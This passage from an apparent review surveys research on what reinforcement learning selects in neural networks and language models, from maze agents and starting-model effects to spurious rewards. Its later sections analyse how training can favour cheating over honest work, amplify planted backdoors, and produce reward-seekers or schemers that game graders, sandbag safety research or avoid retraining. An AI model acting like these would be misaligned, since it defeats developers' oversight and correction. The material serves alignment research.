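Pakman and colleagues found a smaller accuracy gap between random networks and gradient descent with 600 images than with 30, for all three architectures and both datasets they tried. The gap shrank partly because both methods got closer to 100%. With one architecture, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on digits with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These experiments support a large role for volume when data is plentiful, but gradient descent still found better solutions than random sampling in every case.

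### A maze agent that learns in stages

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, apply related ideas to reinforcement learning. Their agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns γᵀ⁻¹, and running out of time earns nothing. In their main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the other 60%. They trained a deep network to choose the moves using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The grid has only 14,520 situations, so they could calculate the exact regret, which is the best possible return minus the policy's return.

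They measure a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Take all the parameter settings near a trained network whose regret exceeds the network's own by at most c. As c shrinks towards zero, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∝ c^λ

For example, suppose a network has one parameter w and its regret is w². Settings with regret below 0.0001 lie within 0.01 of the minimum, and λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, they lie within 0.1, and λ is 1/4. A low LLC means that many nearby settings perform almost equally well. The LLC measures how fast a volume shrinks as the regret threshold falls, whereas the estimate for Pythia measures how large a volume is.

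The theory behind the measure treats learning as Bayesian updating on n episodes. The posterior probability of a region is roughly exp(−F), where

F = n × regret + λ log n

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with higher regret can be more probable at first and less probable later. The switch happens when n / log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. If the LLCs differ by 98 and the regrets by 0.1, this happens at about 8,900 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.01, it happens at about 114,000. If the regrets are equal, the region with the lower LLC stays more probable.

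Elliott and colleagues expected real training to show a similar pattern of sudden falls in regret and rises in LLC. They measured the LLC in 25 runs with γ = 0.98:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese where possible | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

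In a related phase, 2a, the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, ignoring the cheese. Regret stayed nearly level within each main phase and dropped quickly between phases, while the LLC rose. Late in phase 3, the LLC gradually fell although the policy hardly changed. This suggests that training moved towards simpler implementations of the same behaviour.

Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs because they most often produced both transitions. Other settings gave different sequences. With γ = 0.99 and a random cheese position in 60% or 70% of episodes, every run skipped phase 2b. Wasted moves reduce the return less when γ is higher, so the mouse gains less by leaving phase 1 for phase 2b.

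If the cheese is always in the corner during training, policies that go to the corner and policies that go to the cheese earn the same return. Elliott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A bias toward simple policies would explain this, since an agent that always heads for one corner doesn't need to locate the cheese.

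### When the policy generates its own data

The parameter-function map is a property of the network, so it is uneven in reinforcement learning too. The evidence about which solutions training reaches is less applicable, because Mingard and colleagues, Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues all used fixed sets of training images. In reinforcement learning, the current policy determines which situations and actions the next update can learn from.

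In phase 1, the mouse in the maze almost never moves right or down, so it rarely reaches cheese that is below it or to its right. REINFORCE learns nothing from an episode without reward. The long first phase could therefore come from poor exploration as well as from a preference for simple policies. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it keeps training on the images it gets wrong.

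Elliott and colleagues' theory accounts for changing data by reweighting old episodes. An episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that produced it. If the old policy took each of two moves with probability 0.5 and the new one would take both with certainty, the episode gets a weight of 4. Reweighting works only if the old policy sometimes tries the moves that the new one would make.

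The theory also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting situation. This holds in the maze, where moves have fixed results. It fails if the best available action returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, because a lucky episode earns 1 while the best expected return is 0.5. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem describes a Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient-based training matches that learner.

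Language models are even further from the theory's setting because their reward training starts from a single pretrained network. A solution's closeness to that network may therefore matter much more than its volume under random initial weights.

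## What the starting model decides in language-model training

A language model has already learned many behaviours from pretraining when reward training begins. When asked to solve an equation, it may already produce an algebraic solution, a series of guesses or a short Python program. Reward training makes the better of these responses more common, but it can't reward a response the model never produces.

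Suppose a model uses a method with probability p on each attempt, and training compares attempts in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains the method is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 57% if p is 10%, 7.7% if p is 1%, and 0.08% if p is 1 in 10,000. In the last case, there is still about a 45% chance that the method never appears in a run with 1,000 groups.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that the starting model matters in practice. Yue and colleagues found that reward training improves a model's first answer, but that the trained model rarely solves problems the original couldn't solve in many attempts. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on known data and found that reward training made them settle on one of the output formats in that data. A correct answer can earn the same reward in any of several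 formats, so the reward alone doesn't explain which one a model settles on.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the role of the starting model by building its behaviours themselves. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice questions. They labelled each question "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and used the same questions under both labels.

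The model first learned to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the character's name, which shows which character the model is imitating. After 1,500 examples, the model responded as each character about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on reward, using 480 questions that all had label A. A correct answer earned the reward, whatever name came before it. The table shows averages over five seeds.

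| Measure | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of responding as Alice | about 50% | about 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Training on label B selected Bob instead and produced the opposite failure. The model still had the knowledge it needed, because the questions were the same under both labels.

The rise in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.63 looks small given that the share of Alice responses doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to always taking the model's most probable output when they measured accuracy, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

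Alice replaced Bob during reward training because Bob refuses under label A and earns nothing. But reward doesn't explain why the trained model refuses under label B, which never appeared in reward training. A policy that answered correctly under both labels would have earned at least as much as Alice. The original Gemma model, which had not learned to refuse under either label, scored 65.1% in the same test, slightly more than the model after reward training. Answering correctly under both labels was no longer in the mixture when reward training began, because every imitation example came from a character that refuses under one label.

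A larger version used six labels, A to F, and 20 characters, one for each possible set of three labels to answer. Reward training on labels A, D and F raised the probability of the character that answers exactly those three to nearly 1. Accuracy rose to about 60% on the three trained labels and fell to zero on the others. That character earned clearly more reward than the other 19, of which nine answer two of the trained labels, nine answer one and one answers none. A character that answered all six labels would have earned the same reward, but the mixture did not include one. If training had covered only A and D, four characters would have tied for the highest reward.

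Another version includes such a tie. The labels are the years 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answers questions up to its cutoff year and refuses later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80% of the imitation examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers to 2025 questions. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these, so they earn equal rewards, but the 2025 policy rose to 81% of responses, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 policy. The ratio between them was 3 to 1 in the examples and more than 4 to 1 after training, which fits the amplification that ordinary policy gradient produces. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model's starting ratio may have differed from the ratio in the examples.

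Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero, even after a second round of training on 2026 questions. A policy that also answered 2027 questions would have earned the same reward in both rounds, but the model had no such policy for training to strengthen.

The two-character result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. It was less consistent when Alice reasoned in English and Bob in Chinese. After training on label B, the model sometimes still reasoned in English under label A and occasionally answered correctly. All these models had sharply separate behaviours by design, and the two-character models showed each one often at the start. A useful behaviour may be much rarer in an ordinary pretrained model.

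### How rare a useful behaviour can be

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how rare a useful action can be before reward training misses it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew how often the models had seen each action. In one kind of game, the agent must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. In most games, the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games, the key never works and the hammer always does.

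A failed key could be bad luck or a sign that the key is useless. After k failures, the probability that it is useless is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The probability π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If one attempt remains, using the hammer succeeds with probability π and using the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is better once π exceeds 44%. A good agent therefore tries the key first and switches to the hammer if the key fails twice.

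The researchers varied how often the example games showed this switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then rewarded the models for escaping the room in time. Each run had 102,400 attempts, divided into groups of 4, 16 or 64 at the same problem.

| Frequency of the switch in the example games | Group size | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23 | 4 | 9 of 10 |
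| 1 in 23 | 16 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | 64 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 in 232 or rarer | 4, 16 and 64 | 0 of 90 |

When the starting model switched from the key to the hammer too rarely, reward training made the switch even rarer. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and cut the hammer's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half.

A policy that never switches does worse than the best policy only in the 5% of games in which the key is useless, so its return is at most 0.05 below the best. Policies that switch and policies that never switch are therefore both near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.05. How often the starting model switched strongly affected which kind training produced.

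Chance also affected the results. The models faced nine kinds of obstacle, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned the switch for all nine, 138 for none and only 19 for some. At the lowest frequency where any run succeeded, 10 of 30 did. Since runs with the same configuration could either succeed or fail, a single run near the boundary is weak evidence of what the training method can do.

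Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds before training. A group can teach the switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. The expected number of such groups in a run is

Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ ]

where N is the group size and qᵢ is the starting model's chance of switching and winning on one attempt at the problem in group i. About one run in ten learned the switch when this number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

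The formula explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With groups of 256, a run has only 400 groups, and the key is useless in about 20 of them. The run can learn the switch from at most those 20, and only one of ten such runs learned it. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups.

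### Equally accurate models can offer different material

A starting model's average accuracy doesn't determine how much reward training can learn from its attempts. GRPO can learn about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

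Two models can each get half of their answers right, one by having a 50% chance on every problem and the other by always solving half the problems and never solving the rest. When each model answers a problem eight times, the first produces a useful comparison between right and wrong answers in 99% of groups, and the second in none.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on more varied examples makes later reward training more effective. They selected two sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo3-7B, an openly available language model, on each set and then gave both copies the same reward training on puzzles.

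The model that began with varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts on types of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning examples. Across all the test puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other model missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. Each condition had a single run, so some of this gap could be due to chance, although the advantage also appeared in other models.

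The evidence for the explanation is weaker. In a separate comparison on mathematics, before reward training, the model with varied examples produced both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of 64 prompts, against 46.9% for the other model, a difference of only five prompts. Still, the model with varied examples had more to learn from, despite its slightly lower average accuracy.

### Documents that change how a model generalises

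The starting model can also affect what it learns from identical examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their method, Model Spec Midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on documents about its intended values. (A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave.)

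Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to favour pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second favoured accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the fine-tuning statements were the same, the difference came from the earlier documents. The effect required documents that presented the preferences as a consequence of the values, not ones that merely mentioned both.

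This experiment used imitation, and The Decoder notes that the researchers did not test the method under reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training can determine which behavior a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not that the same effect would occur there.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, independently found a similar effect in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews, and another on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about qualifications and turn-taking. Both models then learned to imitate the same 8,192 decisions, in which the two approaches always agree, so their training differed only in the documents. When the approaches later disagreed, the first model chose the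 cheapest crew 92% of the time, and the second followed the charter 90% of the time.

### Improvement from random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they are useful for studying what the starting model contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics with random rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that began with 49.4% accuracy on the MATH-500 test set.

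| What earns the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer that matches a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any response, at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families usually improved little or got worse under the uninformative rewards, although correct rewards did help the OLMo models. Random rewards can therefore improve one model without being a generally effective way to train.

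Shao and colleagues found that, before training, the Qwen model already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of responses, although it couldn't run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, code appeared in about 90% or more of responses, even when the rewards were uninformative.

Using code more often can explain only part of the improvement. If the model had used code in every response, and its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, its overall accuracy would have risen 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. Training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate with code, without it, or both.

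Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen common habits through a feature of GRPO called clipping. Clipping limits how far a round of updates can change the probability of a token, which is a word or part of a word. If the limit is 20%, once a token's probability has risen by that much, more reward won't raise it further, but a penalty can still lower it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach this ceiling, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but the matching limit on falls still applies. Under random rewards, this asymmetry gives common tokens a slight upward push.

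Later work disputes this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Results from Shao and colleagues partly fit the contamination explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were too new for the model to have seen, the uninformative and weak rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

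*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But the analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also improve on a question it had never seen, so the analysis assumes part of what it is meant to show.

Contamination can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, after 5 billion more tokens of selected text. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

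| Source of the responses | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

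The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so something in the starting model besides the responses it generated affected the result. Chance also affected whether a run achieved the large improvement that the starting model made possible. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which means that the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

A checkpoint's current accuracy does not reliably predict this potential. Mao and colleagues found two other checkpoints that both scored 3.5%. After training that rewarded correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

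Another test used random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs trained on random rewards improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to bring out useful habits that even random rewards can sometimes strengthen.

Wrong labels can also reward what a model already does. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model earned 149% more reward when the labels came from its own past mistakes, which it already tended to make, than when they were correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels of this kind, while Llama models got worse on the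 test when 50% or more were wrong. Yet the Llama model's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same at every level of error, so the difference was not visible in the reward curve.

### How reward training can overcome the starting point

A rare behaviour can still become dominant if it earns more reward and appears often enough for training to reinforce it. In the experiment with years, the 2026 policy supplied 5% of the original examples. After the second round, which rewarded answers to 2026 questions, it accounted for 96% of responses.

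More training can also find behaviours that a shorter run misses. In the experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, none of the ordinary runs had learned the switch that appeared in 1 in 232 decisions. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the number their formula predicted.

A trained model can also behave in ways that never appeared during training. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle, but its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. Reward on other obstacles had strengthened a general skill of changing tools after repeated failures, which the model applied to this one too.

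The size of the reward advantage matters along with the starting frequency. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty checker rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain word. The larger the product of the word's reward advantage and its initial frequency, the more accuracy fell. The same product determines how much an action's logit changes in the three-action model.

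Baines and colleagues found that a few clear examples could outweigh extensive earlier training. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 crew decisions, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite approach. The model trained on charter documents then followed the charter in 13% of cases, down from 90%. The other model chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases, down from 92%. The models learned from these examples by imitation, but the results show how weak a preference can be if it never conflicted with another during fine-tuning.

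In a separate test with reward training, Baines and colleagues kept all the decisions ambiguous. They compared a model trained on charter documents with a control model that was not. After imitation, the two models differed by 34% in how often they followed the charter. After reward training without written reasoning, they differed by only 8%, and both chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

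The two approaches earned equal rewards when carried out correctly, so their final rewards cannot explain why the difference almost disappeared. Without written reasoning, choosing the lowest price may be easier than applying several charter rules, so it could have earned more reward while the models were still making mistakes. When the models could reason in writing, reward training reduced the effect of the documents only slightly. The model trained on charter documents often included charter rules in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

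OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through imitation and reward training on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. They still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores for good behaviour did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents.

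OpenAI reports that the effects of the documents tended to disappear during this later training. For the agent tests, the documents may instead have had little influence from the start because the tasks were so different. Running those tests on the three models immediately before and after reward training would show whether the training removed a difference between them or none existed.

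## When differences in reward settle the outcome

A starting model's habits can determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours it ends up with, but they have much less lasting influence when one behaviour earns more. Geodesic illustrates this with a version of the three-action model in which a language model can work honestly, cheat or fail. Cheating always earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and honest work earns 0.8 on average because 20% of the tasks are too hard for the model to do honestly.

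Suppose the model starts with 30% honest work, 10% cheating and 60% failure. Its average reward is 0.34, so honest work has an advantage of 0.46 and cheating 0.66. Ordinary policy gradient raises the logit of honest work by 0.138 and that of cheating by 0.066. The logit of honest work rises about twice as much, even though honest work earns less reward, because the model does it three times as often.

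This changes as the model improves. The advantage of honest work shrinks to zero as the average reward approaches 0.8, but at that point cheating still has an advantage of 0.2. Solving the equations for very small steps gives the following course:

| Training time | Average reward | Honest work | Cheating | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3.7 | 0.58 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
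| 16 | 0.78 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| 41 | 0.88 | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| 74 | 0.97 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

If the developer stopped at time 16, the model would be mostly honest. Training it about five times as long, with the same reward function and starting point, would make it cheat. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that training with the exact gradient always reaches the highest-reward action eventually in this setting. Geodesic leaves open whether a policy built differently could stay at a worse solution permanently.

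### Gap size, training time and exploration

How long a favourable start lasts depends on the size of the reward gap and on the algorithm. The next table shows when cheating becomes as common as honest work. The two algorithms use different units for their steps, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Honest and cheating shares at the start | Reward for honest work | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
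|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.8 | 41 | 5.5 |
| 39% and 1% | 0.8 | about 7,200 | 18 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.98 | about 2,500 | 55 |

Under ordinary policy gradient, cutting the initial share of cheating from 10% to 1% makes cheating take nearly 180 times as long to take over. Under natural policy gradient, it takes only about three times as long, because the log-odds of cheating rise at a constant rate equal to the reward gap. A smaller gap also delays cheating under both algorithms. So even if enough training would overcome the starting point, a run of realistic length may be too short.

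The later rise in cheating is hard to predict from the reward curve. When cheating starts at 1%, its share first falls below 0.1% while the average reward settles near 0.8. The reward then barely changes for thousands of units of training time, so a developer could easily conclude that learning had finished.

These calculations use exact gradients. A real run can reinforce cheating only when the model samples it, and at a share of 0.08%, only about one in 160 groups of eight attempts contains any. Sampling can also make cheating emerge sooner. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups, the model learned to cheat in some runs because it happened to sample cheating early, even from some starting points where it would have stayed honest for the whole run under the exact gradient.

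Language models do move towards behaviours that earn more reward if they already sample them often enough. In the locked-chest game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the key usually works, so most rewarded attempts used it. Training still moved the model towards the better choice when the evidence was against the key, in all six combinations of training objective and group size tested. With small groups and a switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 example decisions, training closed 83% of the gap to the best policy.

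The same can happen with unwanted behaviours. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with different loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a planted habit rose from at most 0.2% of cases to between 40% and 98% on the training tasks because it earned more reward than the model's own attempts.

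Whether training reinforces a shortcut also depends on how good the model already is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) analyses a wrong answer that faulty checkers accept on some prompts and reject on others. An update on one prompt also changes the answer's probability on similar prompts. To a first approximation, this effect makes the answer more common if the fraction of its uses that the checkers accept exceeds the model's current pass rate. The fraction gives more weight to prompts that influence the others more strongly. If checkers accept the answer 30% of the time, the effect strengthens it in a model that passes 20% of its attempts and weakens it in one that passes 40%. Cheating that always works has no such limit, because honest work can't score higher.

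### The behavioral selection model

Predicting how a trained model will behave in new situations takes more than a list of actions and their rewards. In December 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), an essay that tries to provide what else is needed. It treats an AI's decisions as the joint result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect the AI's actions. A pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of actions more, or does so in more situations. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it causes increases the pattern's influence.

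One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates its work. Training strengthens patterns that help the agent pass tests, because they raise the reward. If some of the tests are wrong, a pattern of aiming only at correct code earns less reward than one of also satisfying the wrong tests. A pattern of aiming for a high number in the log file gains influence if the agent gets that number by passing tests, but not if the agent edits the file and leaves the reward used in training unchanged.

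Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favours actions that the AI expects to lead to X. They use these terms to summarise what the AI does in different situations, without assuming that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and goals. In their simplified account of training, three families of motivations can earn the maximum reward.

Fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at something that directly causes selection. The best known are reward-seekers, which aim at reward. An influence-seeker aims at its own influence over the AI's later behaviour. The two would act alike on ordinary training tasks but could act differently if developers tested the AI by offering a high reward for something harmful. The reward-seeker would do it for the reward, while the influence-seeker would refuse because doing it might lead the developers to retrain it.

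Schemers want to be selected because it lets them pursue another goal. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run may seek high reward in training so that it can influence events after deployment. It earns the maximum reward only while doing so remains its best plan. It may give up some reward by deliberately underperforming on safety research, for instance.

The third family consists of what Mallen and Shlegeris call optimal kludges. These are mixtures of narrower motivations and habits that together produce the highest-reward action in every training situation. One component might apply only to programming tests and another only to conversations. Depending on the components, the agent could behave in deployment much as it did in training, or quite differently.

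The families are reward-equivalent in training, so selection does not favor one over another. Mallen and Shlegeris attribute the outcome to an "implicit prior", their term for everything besides selection that makes one pattern more likely than another. It includes habits from pretraining, which they think still strongly influence current models. Some models probably finish training without certain reward hacks only because they never tried them. Other parts of the prior favor different patterns. A single general motivation might need fewer parameters than a kludge, but a kludge can act faster because it needs less reasoning. There are also more possible long-term goals for a schemer than there are kinds of fitness-seeker, though Belrose and Pope's objection shows why counting them is not enough without a probability for each.

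Redwood Research's later essay *Fitness-Seekers* compares the first two families more closely. A schemer needs a computation that checks whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes in training, the check never affects the model's actions and could gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a reason to give schemers a lower prior, but it depends on whether the extra computation goes unused.

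The prior matters even for patterns that earn less than the maximum, because training stops before selection is complete. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, which the replicator equation expresses in a simple form. Suppose the behaviour that developers intend starts with a 99% share and earns a reward of 0.95, while reward-seeking starts with 1% and earns 1. Although the difference in reward stays the same throughout, reward-seeking's share is only 11% at training time 50, then reaches 50% at time 92 and 95% at time 150.

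After training, developers test a model and may retrain or discard it if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a strict reward-seeker is then no longer among the patterns most likely to survive selection, because it can reveal itself in a test that an influence-seeker would pass. This second round of selection favours good behaviour over a convincing imitation only to the extent that developers can distinguish the two in testing.

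### Why varied training can favour a general strategy

A kludge needs a suitable habit for each kind of task. When training adds a new kind, the kludge has no habit for it, while an AI that reasons about what its grader will reward may already be able to handle it. The March 2026 essay *Physics of RL* turns this argument into a mathematical model with four quantities.

*Propensity* is the probability p that the AI reasons about its grader in a given environment. *Skill* is its success rate, which can be different with such reasoning (a) and without it (b). Average success is then

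p·a + (1 − p)·b

Training raises p when a is greater than b and lowers it when b is greater. *Learnability* is how quickly a skill improves with practice. The AI practices a skill only when it uses it, so a rarely used strategy also improves slowly. *Transfer* is how much practice or a change in propensity in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local habit in two ways. It can work better from the start, provided the local habit doesn't catch up too soon, or it can start no better but improve fast enough to pull ahead. Both skills can eventually reach perfect success, so the gap between them may close while p is still small. Training then stops raising p, and the AI continues to rely mostly on its local habit.

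Training in more environments changes how fast each skill improves. Suppose that practising a local habit in one environment gives 1% of the same benefit in each of the others, and that practising grader reasoning gives 10%. With 101 equally common environments trained in parallel, the local habits improve 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times as fast as they would with one environment, and grader reasoning improves 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast. A strategy can therefore win when the environments are trained together even if it would have lost in each one alone.

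*Physics of RL* finds that the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win rises as its initial propensity falls, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes. If a tenfold drop in propensity requires three times as many environments, a hundredfold drop requires about nine times as many. The pattern persisted in simulations that placed environments at random in an abstract space, made transfer depend on the distance between them, and gave each its own starting skills and learnabilities. The simulations still assumed that grader reasoning helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, so they alone are no reason to accept the conclusion for anyone who doubts either assumption.

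The model improves on the behavioral selection model by separating a motivation from the skill with which the AI pursues it. A reader of the essay commented that the older model did not treat learnability separately. Under that model, training would select the reward-seeking patterns that already use the most effective strategies. The newer model also allows for a pattern that earns little reward at first but improves quickly, perhaps because thinking about reward leads the AI to try more promising approaches.

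### Measuring the pressures

The quantities in *Physics of RL* are hard to observe in a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model and how strong each pressure is. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation for a similar purpose, and its estimates closely followed the changes they observed in language models trained with GRPO.

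Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Adding environments without adding computing leaves fewer attempts for each one. If a developer has enough computing for 100,000 attempts, ten environments get 10,000 each, while 1,000 environments get only 100 each. With 1,000 environments, training has far fewer chances to improve a habit that is useful in just one of them, but all 100,000 attempts can still improve a strategy that works everywhere.

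The variety of training tasks is probably not the only influence on reward-seeking in practice, and experiments are needed to measure its effect. Apollo Research measured an increase in reward-seeking during one training run, but one sequence of tasks is not enough to determine how much of the increase came from their variety.

### The cost of a general strategy

Readers of *Physics of RL* objected that its model ignores the resources skills require. Reasoning about a grader takes time and uses some of the network's capacity. If it helps only when the AI also has the relevant local skill, training might do better to improve that skill directly. But accounting for resources can also favour a general strategy, since one skill that serves a thousand environments may take fewer resources to learn than a thousand separate ones.

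Suppose that training deducts 0.01 from the reward whenever the model reasons about its grader. On familiar tasks, such reasoning raises success from 99.5% to 100%, so it lowers the net reward by 0.005. On unfamiliar tasks, it raises success from 50% to 70%, so it raises the net reward by 0.19. Reasoning about the grader on every task therefore increases the average reward if more than about 2.6% of tasks are unfamiliar. But a policy that does so only on unfamiliar tasks gets a higher reward still. Varied training tasks would therefore favour a policy that uses local habits on familiar tasks and reasons about the grader on unfamiliar ones, as long as the model can tell which tasks are unfamiliar.

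Mallen and Shlegeris allow for this, since a fitness-seeker could also use quick habits where they suffice. Such a mixture would look like an ordinary kludge on familiar tasks. The model's general strategy would become visible only on tasks that its habits didn't cover.

Another comment questioned whether breadth is what defines reward-seeking. Arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. Varied training could strengthen arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work instead of reward-seeking, and if these skills raise success enough, reasoning about the grader adds little. The argument from variety supports general skills as a class, but it supports reward-seeking in particular only where knowing what the grader rewards helps beyond ability at the task, as with a faulty checker.

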